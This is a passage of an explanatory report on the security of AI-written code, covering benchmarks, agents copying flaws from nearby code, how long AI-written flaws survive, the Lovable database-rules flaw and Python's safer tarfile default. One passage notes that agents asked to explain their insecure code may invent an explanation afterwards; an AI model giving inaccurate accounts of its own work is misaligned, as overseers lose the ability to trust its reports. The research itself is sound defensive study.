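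SusVibes also compares two versions of Gemini in three agent programs. Gemini 3 Pro completed roughly two to three times as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced a larger number of secure solutions. But on tasks that all the tested models solved, only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Newer models have since scored only moderately higher. The *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard that the security company Endor Labs based on SusVibes, lists GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor at 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code. In OpenAI's Codex tool, GPT-5.4 scored 21.8% for secure code and GPT-5.5 scored 22.4%, a difference of about one task.

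In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. They built the tasks from 150 vulnerabilities and asked for each feature at three scales: a function, a file and a large part of a project. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks, and did so at all three scales for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

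The researchers deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so these numbers don't mean that three quarters of the code from current models is insecure. Agents almost never avoided flaws that involved a rule missing from the request. For example, a request for an invoice page may not say which customers are allowed to see it. A careful programmer would ask, but the researchers had turned off the tools that let an agent ask questions.

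Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, given no instruction about security, wrote secure, working code 86.7% of the time on a set of 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). The difference from 25.1% probably reflects the tasks more than the models. A single percentage for "AI-written code" is therefore of little use without a description of what the model had to write.

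Task size alone doesn't determine which flaws are hard. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that larger tasks reduced the share of working code but not its security. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from real projects, five models did reasonably well on local problems but solved none of the cryptography tasks. Choosing a strong password hash is evidently much easier for them than using encryption correctly throughout a program.

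### Agents that copy flaws from the surrounding code

Even the newest models write less secure code when a project already contains similar insecure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3, using 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one task and insecure in the other, for instance because it lacked a length check.

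On average, the agents' success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure projects. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where three of the agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones. The share of new applications that were both secure and working was 3.4 points lower when the existing applications were insecure than when there were none. The 20 pairs in the first experiment were chosen because closely related code existed, so the 35.4-point drop applies to cases where copying is most likely.

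This differs from the experiment in which six models saw one vulnerable function and then solved a different problem. Seeing the function had no statistically significant effect, but it had little to do with the task. An agent working in a real project looks for code that does something similar to its task and tries to match it, which is usually what a developer wants.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their insecure code, the agents attributed it to existing code in 76.5% of cases. An agent can invent such an explanation afterwards, but the controlled comparison supports this one. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it but did not use that knowledge while writing.

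An unpatched copy can therefore cause new flaws in the same project. If the chat server still contains the old `read_name` and its developer asks an agent for a similar function to read room titles, the agent may leave out the length check there too, even though it might have included it in an empty project. Using a newer model doesn't remove this risk, but patching `read_name` would reduce it.

### Changing the model itself

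A developer can correct a model's insecure coding patterns by changing its training data, training it further or altering the finished weights. Filtering the data more than halved the share of flagged functions in the experiment by Improta and colleagues, but it requires a new training run.

Security fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of secure code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on whether the code withstands attacks as well as whether it passes functional tests, training can favour an answer with a length check over one without it.

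Measuring security alone can make fine-tuning look more successful than it is, because broken code can still count as secure. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) retested several methods, including SafeCoder. CodeQL rated 64.8% of SafeCoder's output secure, but only 3.0% was secure and also worked. The 3.0% is a strict measure, since the code had to pass three separate security checks as well as its functional tests, and a false alarm in any check counted against it. Still, across the methods, between 37% and 60% of the output did not work but was counted as secure.

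Santos de Moura and colleagues are more optimistic about this kind of training for specific weaknesses. They suggest adding log injection to the training examples, since the secure version differs from the insecure one by a single step. But wider training can have side effects. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that fine-tuning often fails to serve security goals.

Two other methods aim to change a finished model more narrowly. Model editing alters selected weights to change a particular response, and unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain material. Both are better suited to changing a fact or removing a memorised passage than to fixing a missing length check, because the same `memcpy` call is safe if an earlier line has already checked the length. Simply making the model less likely to write `memcpy` would also damage correct code.

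### Instructions, documents and tests

Developers who use an assistant can change its input but not its weights. The simplest method is to ask for secure code. The next table gives the share of tasks where the code worked, and the share where it was also secure, before and after changes to the input. The last two rows come from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), which used BaxBench, a benchmark that runs attacks on web applications written by models.

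| Help given | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|
| Model lists likely weaknesses first (SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet) | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness (SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet) | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| General request for security (48 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |
| Reminder written to match the attacks (BaxBench) | 87% → 69% | 61% → 58% |
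| Security requirements supplied during the work (BaxBench) | 87% → 80% | 61% → 69% |

In every row, the help made working code less common. The general request improved the final result by barely one point, and the BaxBench reminder lowered it slightly, although the code that worked was more often secure. The BaxBench percentages combine three runs of 28 applications each, so a difference of two or three points is only a couple of applications.

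Naming the exact weakness helped Claude 4 Sonnet with only about three more tasks in a hundred. An agent may know that a task involves access control without knowing the right rule for that application. Zhao and colleagues had also included a general security reminder in the original test, so their baseline figures reflect some help.

Sun and colleagues found that agents repeated more of the surrounding flaws when told to follow the project's style. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. Developers often tell agents to follow a project's style, and they may not realise that this instruction also covers insecure habits.

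Retrieval adds relevant documents to the request, such as a guide to secure coding or a description of a recent vulnerability. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that retrieval improved security more than a simple instruction did, but the added text sometimes distracted models from the task. Having a model analyse the risks of each task gave the best average result across six models.

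A safer library can work even better than advice. Many websites identify users by a signed token, and a program that checks one should accept only the signing method it expects. In the CWEval tests, 73% of working Go programs failed to enforce this, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted method before it will read a token, so the models had to write the secure version. Python did worse with YAML, a format for configuration files. The Python tasks imported an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working programs were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default.

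*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) similarly found that when two agents built the same web app, their security scores depended mostly on the framework, the ready-made structure they built it on. Library maintainers can therefore prevent some flaws in AI-written code without changing any model, if the model uses the library.

The remaining option is to check the code before accepting it. An agent can run security tests, read the failures and revise the code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) followed 2,705 such attempts and found that this repaired some of the failed programs, though no way of presenting the failures was best in all settings. Tests can reveal only the flaws they cover. Repeated revision without good tests can add serious vulnerabilities, according to earlier research in the survey by Wu, Li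 and colleagues.

A separate review makes sense because agents recognise many of the flaws they write. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 64.2%. Those scores aren't comparable with the 25.1% on ordinary feature requests, but they are consistent with the finding that models do better when the request is about security.

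### Flaws disclosed after the training cutoff

A model can sometimes avoid a flaw that became public after its training cutoff. Suppose upstream publishes the fix for `read_name` a month after a model's cutoff. The model has never seen the fix but has seen many other functions that check a length before copying. It may write the check from that general knowledge, or leave it out for the same reason as before. In the bug experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o's balance between bug and fix was about the same for newer bugs as for older ones. This suggests missing one patch may make little difference when the mistake is common.

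The situation is worse when the disclosure changes what counts as safe. Imagine that researchers discover a way to attack a popular library function that every tutorial recommends. The model's training corpus then contains many examples of the function and no warning. Its weights can't reflect the discovery until

1. a later model's training cutoff passes,
2. the developer finishes training, testing and releasing that model, and
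3. people switch to it.

Even then, the old examples will still outnumber the new advice for some time. The change from MD5 to stronger password hashes shows that newer practice can eventually replace older practice, but it doesn't always. For example, the newest DeepSeek models still loaded YAML and similar data insecurely in almost all their working programs, although a safe function was available.

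During this delay, an assistant has to learn of the problem from the web, a current document or an up-to-date scanner, and it may not check any of them. Users who ask for a new feature rarely mention recent vulnerabilities, and when an agent can already recall a function that works, little prompts it to check whether the function is still safe.

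## When a model improves, what happens to the code it already wrote?

Code that an AI coding assistant has already written stays the same when the model improves, so a flaw in it remains until someone edits the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* tracked the code that assistants had added to 6,299 public projects and found that 22.7% of the problems in it were still there in the latest version. Most of these problems only made the code harder to maintain, and the study gives no separate figure for security flaws, so there is little direct evidence on how long AI-written vulnerabilities last.

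### One flaw and two models

Suppose a developer who is building a ticket machine asks an assistant for a function that reads a passenger's name. The assistant uses model A, which leaves out the length check, as in `read_name`. The dates here are invented:

| Date | Event | Newest model's answer | Ticket machine's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Model A writes the function and the developer commits it | No check | No check |
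| June 2025 | Stations install the machines | No check | No check |
| January 2026 | A researcher reports that model A often omits this check | No check | No check |
| May 2026 | Model B replaces model A | Check | No check |
| December 2026 | The developer uses model B to add new screens | Check | No check |

Training model B had no effect on the ticket machine, which runs code that model A wrote in 2025 and never contacts either model. The machine's owner also has no patch to install. An upstream project can publish one corrected function, but model A may have written a different version for each person who asked, and model A's developer usually can't tell which versions ended up in a product.

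Model B might notice the missing check at once if the developer asked it to review the file. But the developer has little reason to ask, because the function works and the researcher's report was about model A, not the ticket machine. The developer may not remember which functions model A wrote.

### How many AI-written flaws survive?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* ran static analysers on each file before and after every commit that credited an assistant. If a new warning appeared on a line the commit had changed, the study counted it as a problem the commit had introduced. It then looked for the same warning, next to similar code, in the project's latest version.

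| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest problems were about as likely to remain as the newest. One possible explanation is that developers remove most problems early and seldom return to the rest, but the four groups contain different code, so comparing them provides only indirect evidence for this.

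Only 22,687 of the 484,366 problems the researchers found (4.7%) concerned security, so we can infer little about security problems from the overall survival rate. That rate could be 22.7% whether all the security problems survived or none did.

Other parts of the method add uncertainty. Two researchers checked 99 of the problems by hand. About 86% were real, and the program had correctly identified whether the problem survived in about 85%. The program counted a problem as gone if someone had deleted or completely rewritten the file, even if the flaw had moved elsewhere. The researchers searched all branches of each project, so some of the problems counted as gone may never have reached the main version.

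The most common security warning, with 8,677 cases, was for possible path traversal through `path.join` or a similar function. The insecure file server from the 2010 Gist used `path.join` in the same way. A warning doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the code, but some cases were clearly risky. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote code that put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, and the code stayed for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

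### Do projects replace AI-written code sooner?

The same study has no comparison group of human-written code, because developers often use AI without recording it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written code, but it followed lines of code rather than flaws. It covered 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects, and tracked each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended.

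With every pull request weighted equally, projects had changed 24% of the lines written by assistants that a developer supervises (such as Copilot and Codex), 35% of those written by humans, and 38% of those written by Devin, an agent that works more independently. Comparing code within the same projects, Rahman and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.83 for all the agents together, meaning that at any given time an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed than a human's. With every line weighted equally, a few very large pull requests dominated the data and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

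The same researchers tested how much such choices matter in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which analysed the data in 88 ways. Code from supervised assistants almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only three once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Other teams have reached conflicting results, and one found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. In the new analysis, whether agents' code needed more bug fixes depended on how the researchers identified them.

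There is no good evidence that projects quickly discard AI-written code. That is reassuring about its general quality, but it also means a flaw in such code could last as long as one in human-written code. Maintainers also do not seem to check AI-written code more carefully for security. In *Will It Survive?*, testing and security accounted for 3.9% of the commits that changed agents' code and 3.5% of those that changed human code.

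Studies of reverts and bug fixes also disagree. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and that AI-written commits came just before bug fixes less often than chance would predict. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits with AI-written code had slightly more follow-up fixes, and that the code took longer to settle. Neither result is strong evidence about hidden vulnerabilities, because developers don't revert or fix a flaw they haven't noticed.

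### CVEs traced to AI-written code

The most direct record of AI-written vulnerabilities is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI tool and accepting the code with little or no review. The tracker starts from a published vulnerability and finds the commit that fixed it. It then uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, the tracker uses a language model to check whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

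By 24 March 2026 the tracker had found 78 such CVEs since May 2025, 43 of them rated high or critical. It had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix it could trace. The 78 are therefore about 0.7% of the vulnerabilities it could examine.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The increase could reflect less secure code, wider use of AI tools, or more attention to a few projects. Half of the ten newest entries in late March were for one program, OpenClaw. One of these was a path traversal flaw in code that Claude Code had helped write.

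The tracker can't show what share of AI-written flaws survive, because it counts only flaws that have already been repaired at the source. It leaves out flaws that nobody has found.

Many flawed applications will probably never have a CVE. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 live web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. AI agents searched the code for flaws and ran harmless tests on the live sites, then two of the researchers reviewed each remaining case. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the applications. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity, and many let visitors see or change things they shouldn't. The study has no human-written sites for comparison and doesn't show how long the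 flaws had been there, but it shows that many were present in applications already in public use.

### How researchers establish who wrote the code

Most of these studies rely on signatures, such as a bot's account name or a line in the commit message that names Claude as a co-author. Signatures are usually reliable when present but easy to remove. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and Cursor lets them turn it off. A developer who pastes code from a chatbot may leave no signature at all.

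A signature also doesn't prove that AI wrote every line. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests credited to agents and judged that 67% were entirely the agent's work, 22% were a mixture of agent and human work, and 6% had all their important changes written by people. The rest were unclear.

Detecting AI-written code without signatures works poorly so far. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from a large set of commits and trained programs to identify the ones agents had made. Only a third of the commits the best program flagged had originally carried an agent's signature, though some of the others may have been unsigned AI work. The program relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message. Claude Code's messages were typically 73 words long, compared with 10 for people's.

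*AI Code in the Wild* used a detector that works from the code itself and was about 72% accurate in tests. According to the paper's summary, AI-written defects last longer when review is shallow, but the paper gives no survival figures to support this.

Signature-based counts of AI-written flaws are therefore likely too low. Comparisons with human code may also understate any difference, because the "human" group probably contains unsigned AI code.

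### The access-control flaw in Lovable applications

In 2025 Lovable's customers had a widespread security problem, even though their applications shared no file that could be patched. A typical Lovable application sends requests directly from the visitor's browser to a database at another company, Supabase. The key for these requests is public by design. Row-level security, a set of database rules that decides which rows each visitor can read or change, should protect the data. If the rules are missing, anyone can alter the browser's request and ask for the whole table.

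*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer found this flaw in Linkable, a website builder made with Lovable, and extracted about 500 users' email addresses. Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them, or 10.3%. The scan covered only home pages, so it probably missed others, but some of the data it found may have been public on purpose. Both researchers worked at Replit, a Lovable competitor, but they published their method and examples of the exposed data.

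Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right. A month later, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable's database that marked an account as paid.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw under Lovable and notes that the company disputes it, on the grounds that customers are responsible for protecting their own applications' data. One CVE therefore covers flaws in at least 170 separately owned sites, and searching for any of those sites by name would not find it. The record also doesn't link to a commit that fixed the flaw, so the Georgia Tech tracker's method could not have counted it.

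Better defaults at Lovable would protect new applications, but each existing database would still need its own correct rules. Only someone who knows what the application is for can decide whether, say, customers should see each other's reviews. Lovable could identify and notify its customers, which most upstream projects can't do for people who copied their code. Palmer reported that Lovable had not done so by the time the CVE came out.

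A different flaw in 2026 also left existing projects exposed after Lovable had fixed it for new ones. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the flaw, in Lovable's own service, let users read the source code of other people's projects, including database passwords. Lovable ran the faulty service, so it could have fixed the flaw centrally for existing projects too, whereas the 2025 flaw required changes in each customer's database.

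### Default secrets and other repeated flaws

A model can also give many applications the same secret key if it writes a placeholder such as "your-secret-key" and nobody replaces it. An application works normally with the placeholder, so its owner may never notice. An attacker could find likely placeholders by asking the same model for similar programs.

Suppose a model uses one placeholder key in 30% of the sites it writes and another in 10%. If nobody replaces them, an attacker who tries both keys can forge logins on 40% of those sites. A later model that generates a random key would protect only new sites. The owner of each old site would have to create a new key, which would also log out its users.

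Rashidi's count of hard-coded keys doesn't measure how often two programs contained the same key. When the task was specifically about loading a secret, every model appears to have written code that read it from outside the program, which is the safe method. The models could evidently produce the safe method, but often didn't when the key was a minor detail of a larger program.

Other flaws recur without a shared secret or file. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* found recurring pairings of visible features and hidden flaws across 1,050 programs. In programs by Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, payment pages often came with SQL injection warnings. The researchers used these pairings to predict flaws in new applications, but they counted a prediction as successful if at least one predicted flaw was present, and the flaws were scanner warnings, not proven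 attacks.

These repeated flaws act like clones because knowing about one helps an attacker find the others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, attributes such correlated errors to the training data, model families and tools that different programs share. People also make the same mistakes independently. In an earlier experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. But a popular model can repeat its mistakes in far more programs.

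The owners get no upstream notice because there is no upstream function to patch. They could still learn of the problem from the company that built or hosts the application, or from a scanner that tests the live site.

### Old flaws and old versions in new code

Sun and colleagues found that agents tend to imitate similar code in the same project, so an old flaw can also spread into code that a better model writes. If model B repeats the passenger-name function's mistake in a new function, a study based on signatures would attribute the new flaw to model B, although model A made the mistake first.

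Assistants can bring in another kind of old flaw by choosing an outdated dependency. Suppose a model saw version 2.3 of an image library many times in training, but upstream has since fixed a vulnerability in version 2.4. The assistant may write this line in the project's dependency list:

```text
imagelib==2.3
```

The package manager will then install the vulnerable version, even on the project's first day. If the assistant had given only the library's name, the package manager would normally have installed the newest compatible version.

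This mistake is much easier to find than a missing length check, because a dependency scanner can flag version 2.3 and propose 2.4, whether a person or a model chose the older version. The survival figures in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* don't show how common this mistake is, because the researchers left out configuration files, where projects usually list their dependencies.

### Do agents go back and fix old code?

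One clear advantage of AI coding assistants over Stack Overflow is that a developer can ask them to go back and improve old code. In Hysteria2, a tool for managing internet connections, Copilot wrote a command in a way that could have let an attacker add their own commands if outside input ever reached it. A later commit, made with Copilot's help, removed the danger.

Across all the projects in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, AI-written commits fixed 439,817 code smells (problems that make code harder to maintain) and introduced 432,748. They did worse on security, introducing about 1.5 problems for each one they fixed. These numbers come from static analysers, so they may not reflect the balance for serious vulnerabilities.

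In a smaller comparison, *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that had attracted no discussion and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked specifically on security in 675 of more than 33,000 pull requests. Some of the 675 introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal.

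People still appear to do most of the later work on agents' code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found this with every counting method it used, and an earlier study it cites put the human share at about 83% for files that AI had created. The true human share may be lower, since developers can use an assistant without recording it. When an agent did change agent-written code, it was almost always the same agent that had written it.

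Using the same agent could make a security review less effective. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that a flaw gets past both the writer and the reviewer:

P(flaw escapes) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the reviewer is more likely to miss flaws in the tasks where the writer is more likely to make them. Suppose half of all tasks are hard. The writer makes a flaw in 40% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, and the reviewer would miss 50% of flaws in hard tasks and 10% in easy ones. Flaws then escape in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, of all tasks. Multiplying the average rates, 20% and 30%, gives only 6%, because the averages don't reflect that all the flaws are in the tasks where the reviewer performs worst.

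A newer model may have different weaknesses from the model that wrote the code, and a static analyser very likely does. Either could find flaws that the original model would miss, if someone runs it on the old files.

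## Which fixes can reach copies that already exist?

A fix to shared software can reach existing copies that rely on it without anyone having to find or edit them. For example, Python 3.14, released in 2025, gave a risky function a safer default 18 years after the risk became public. Most other remedies require someone to find each copy and persuade its owner to change it. AI tools have made it much faster to find and fix old flaws, but someone still has to update each copy.

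| Remedy | Must someone find each copy? | Must each owner accept an edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream publishes a patch | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders send a patch to each project | Yes | Yes |
| A project replaces its copy with a declared dependency | Yes, once | Yes, and then later updates |
| Shared software gets a safer default | No | No, but someone must install the new version |
| An AI agent searches a project and writes patches | Yes, though the agent does the searching | Yes |

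### A risky default in Python

A tar archive packs many files into one and records the name and folder of each. Python includes a module called `tarfile` that unpacks them:

```python
import tarfile
tar = tarfile.open("photos.tar")
tar.extractall("uploads")
```

An attacker can put a file called `../config.py` in the archive. Older versions of Python followed the two dots, as the insecure file server does, and wrote the file outside `uploads`, replacing any `config.py` already there. This flaw has been on public record since August 2007 (GCVE, *CVE-2007-4559*, 2007).

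Python's documentation warned programmers to inspect untrusted archives before unpacking them. But *PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023), a formal proposal to change Python, points out that the warning did not explain what to look for. Many programmers skipped the inspection or did it incorrectly.

In 2022 researchers at the security company Trellix found the flaw in a commercial product and at first thought it was new. Trellix's *Limiting the Software Supply Chain Attack Surface* reports that they then found more than 300,000 public files that used `tarfile`, about 61% of them vulnerable. With GitHub's help, they counted 2.87 million files that used `tarfile` in about 588,000 repositories. Trellix applied the 61% rate to the repositories and estimated that more than 350,000 were vulnerable.

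That estimate is rough because it applies a percentage from one set of files to a much larger number of repositories. Some of the programs probably unpack only archives that their owners made, in which case an attacker can't exploit the vulnerability.

Programmers also learned to write the unsafe call, which appeared in most of the tutorials Trellix reviewed and in the examples in Python's own documentation. Some developers probably pasted the line and others typed it themselves, so there was no single original file to trace the copies back to.

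### Trellix's 61,895 pull requests

Trellix first tried to repair the projects one by one. Its program scanned a repository, added a check to the vulnerable file and submitted the change as a pull request. According to PortSwigger's *More than 61,000 vulnerabilities patched and counting*, scanning and patching a repository took seconds.

In January 2023 Trellix announced that it had patched 61,895 projects, about 18% of those it estimated were vulnerable. But each owner still had to accept or reject the change, and the announcement doesn't include the number who accepted.

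Some of the pull requests got stuck. TrellixVulnTeam's *CVE-2007-4559 Patch*, sent to a Microsoft Azure project, was still open when the owner archived the repository in March 2023. In another project, a maintainer asked TrellixVulnTeam to make the patch pass the project's automated tests and to remove some stray spaces. Both requests are reasonable, but a small team can't easily handle tens of thousands of such exchanges.

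A finished patch saves the owner work. *Eradicating the Unseen* sent one if the flaw was still there 30 days after its report, partly because some maintainers had said they would welcome a patch but had no time to write it. Even so, only 14% of the projects it contacted fixed the flaw. At that rate, Trellix's pull requests would have repaired about 8,700 projects, or 2.5% of those it estimated were vulnerable.

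Each pull request accepted during the campaign also put another copy of Trellix's check into a project, so a mistake in the check would have had to be corrected in every copy. The check inspected all the files in an archive before unpacking it. Viktorin warns that this is hard to do correctly, because an archive can contain a link (a file that points to another location) that changes where later files end up.

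### How Python changed the default

Viktorin proposed changing Python itself in February 2023. Programmers would be able to choose one of three filters, which decide what an archive may do:

| Filter | Intended use | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `fully_trusted` | Archives from a trusted source | Nothing |
| `tar` | Archives from Unix-like systems | Files that would land outside the chosen folder |
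| `data` | Ordinary data files | The same, plus links that lead outside the folder and special device files |

The Python Steering Council, which decides on such proposals, accepted it. The documentation for Python's *tarfile* confirms that `data` has been the default since version 3.14. The result for an archive that contains `../config.py` depends on the version of Python that runs the three lines above:

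| Python version | Result |
|---|---|
| 3.11 and earlier | Writes the file outside `uploads` |
| 3.12 and 3.13 | Writes the file outside `uploads` and issues a warning |
| 3.14 | Refuses and stops with an error |

The safer default took two extra versions to arrive because some programs depended on the old behaviour. A backup program, for example, may need to restore links and permissions exactly. Python's rules require a warning in at least two releases before a change that could break existing programs.

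The program's text is the same in every row of the table, so Python 3.14 protects the line whether a developer typed it, pasted it from a tutorial or accepted it from an AI coding assistant. It also protects private code that Trellix could not have searched. Even if a model learned the unsafe call from old tutorials and keeps writing it, users with Python 3.14 will get the safer behaviour. This avoids the long wait for new advice to enter a training corpus and outweigh the old examples.

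The method works only when the flaw comes from how a program calls shared software. Node.js could hardly protect the insecure file server by changing how `path.join` treats two dots, because many legitimate programs rely on the current behavior. For `read_name`, the closest equivalent is a compiler option that makes `memcpy` stop the program when the copy would overrun an array of known size. This turns a possible takeover into a crash, but someone has to rebuild each program with the option on.

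### Where the new default fails

Programs that run on older versions of Python still get the unsafe default. Viktorin added the filters to Python 3.11 in April 2023, and a similar change added them to Python 3.9 in May. Both updates kept the old default, and the 3.11 update also left out the warning because Python doesn't add new warnings in minor updates. A program on either version is protected only if someone edits it to request a safer filter or the supplier of that copy of Python changes the default. Viktorin, who works for the Linux company Red Hat, designed the change so that suppliers could do this even for older versions.

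Very old copies of Python may never change. Debian's *CVE-2007-4559* lists the flaw as unfixed and "unimportant" in the packages for Python 2.3 and 2.4. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the programs in Trellix's estimate now run on Python 3.14, so the practical effect of the new default is unknown.

A program can also override the default. A developer who saw the warning in Python 3.12 could have silenced it like this:

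```python
tar.extractall("uploads", filter="fully_trusted")
```

That line is still unsafe on Python 3.14. It is at least easier to notice in a review than the original, which looked harmless.

The filters have had flaws too. In June 2025 OSV's *PSF-2025-9* (2025) disclosed that an archive could still write files outside the chosen folder when a program used the `data` or `tar` filter. Tenable's *CVE-2025-4517* rates this flaw critical. A second flaw, described in OSV's *PSF-2025-7* (2025), let links point outside the folder. Both flaws affected programs whose developers had followed the new advice and programs that relied on the new default.

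Python's maintainers can correct a filter in one place, and the correction protects every program that uses the filter once someone installs the update. But no filter blocks every attack, so Python's documentation still advises programmers to inspect untrusted archives and limit how much disk space and memory they can use.

### Does the upstream patch fit the copy?

Where no shared default can help, someone has to patch each copy, and the upstream patch often doesn't fit. In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) searched 2,000 popular C and C++ projects with MOVERY, a clone detector that recognises altered copies, and found 3,989 vulnerable clones of code with known CVEs. About half couldn't be patched with the upstream fix unchanged.

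Woo and colleagues counted a patch as usable only if the copy contained every line to be deleted and the three unchanged lines on either side of each change, which show where it belongs. The chat server's exact copy of `read_name` would pass this test. The printer driver's copy would fail, because the patch looks for `char buf[64];` and the driver has `char label[64];`. The added line would be wrong too, since the driver needs this version:

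```c
if (n > sizeof label) return;
```

Of the 3,989 clones, 1,959 (49.1%) failed the test. Of these, 390 lacked a line that the patch deletes, and the other 1,569 lacked a neighbouring line. About two thirds of the failures happened because developers had edited the copied function. The rest happened because the clone was copied from a different version of the original project.

PHP, for example, contained an older, modified copy of the Libzip library. When Libzip fixed CVE-2017-14107, its patch called a function that PHP's copy did not use, so the PHP team had to rewrite the line containing that call.

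This doesn't mean that half the clones are hard to repair, since many need only a small adjustment. Woo and colleagues also found some that needed an entirely new patch. The percentage also depends on MOVERY's accuracy. In a much smaller test by Bui and colleagues, about half of MOVERY's reports were false alarms.

Tools that recommend patches automatically have the same difficulty. SRCVUL, by Alomari and colleagues, stores the official patch with each known vulnerability and suggests it when it finds a match. If the match is an altered copy, someone will often have to adapt the patch. A language model could probably handle simple cases like the printer driver's renamed variables, but the code's owner would still have to check and accept the result.

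Even a patch that fits may be incomplete. Of 8,100 published security patches, 476 (5.9%) later needed another patch, and public vulnerability databases did not mention the later patch in 85% of those cases. Only 239 of the 476 definitely left a security problem. One of them was a 2014 fix in the database program PostgreSQL, which its developers completed in 2020. Greenplum, a database built on PostgreSQL, still had only the first fix when Woo and colleagues reported the problem to its developers, who have since corrected it.

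### Replacing a copy with a dependency

A project can avoid repeated manual patching by replacing its copy with a declared dependency. To do this, the photo viewer's maintainers would have to find the copied code, decide what to do with any changes they made to it, and check that the program works with the current upstream version. After that, a dependency tool can propose each update.

Projects can accept such updates quickly. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined 35,411 pull requests in nf-core, a community that maintains shared programs for analysing scientific data. Maintainers merged 98% of the updates proposed by the tool Renovate and 72% of those proposed by Dependabot. Half of the merged updates from each tool went in within about 13 hours. These figures cover all kinds of updates, not only security fixes. The community also merged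 92% of all its pull requests, so less active projects would probably do worse.

Many projects keep their copies because of the initial work needed to replace them. Woo and colleagues observed that developers often apply only the fixes they need instead of updating a whole component, for example because a newer version may not be compatible with their program. A project like PHP would also have to give up its local changes or persuade the upstream maintainers to adopt them. For a function as short as `read_name`, a new dependency may be more trouble than it saves.

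AI-written code usually has no upstream project to declare as a dependency. A developer can still replace it with an established library that does the same job and will receive fixes when someone finds a flaw. A file server that a chatbot wrote from scratch is a good candidate for replacement.

### AI tools and the flood of fixes in Linux

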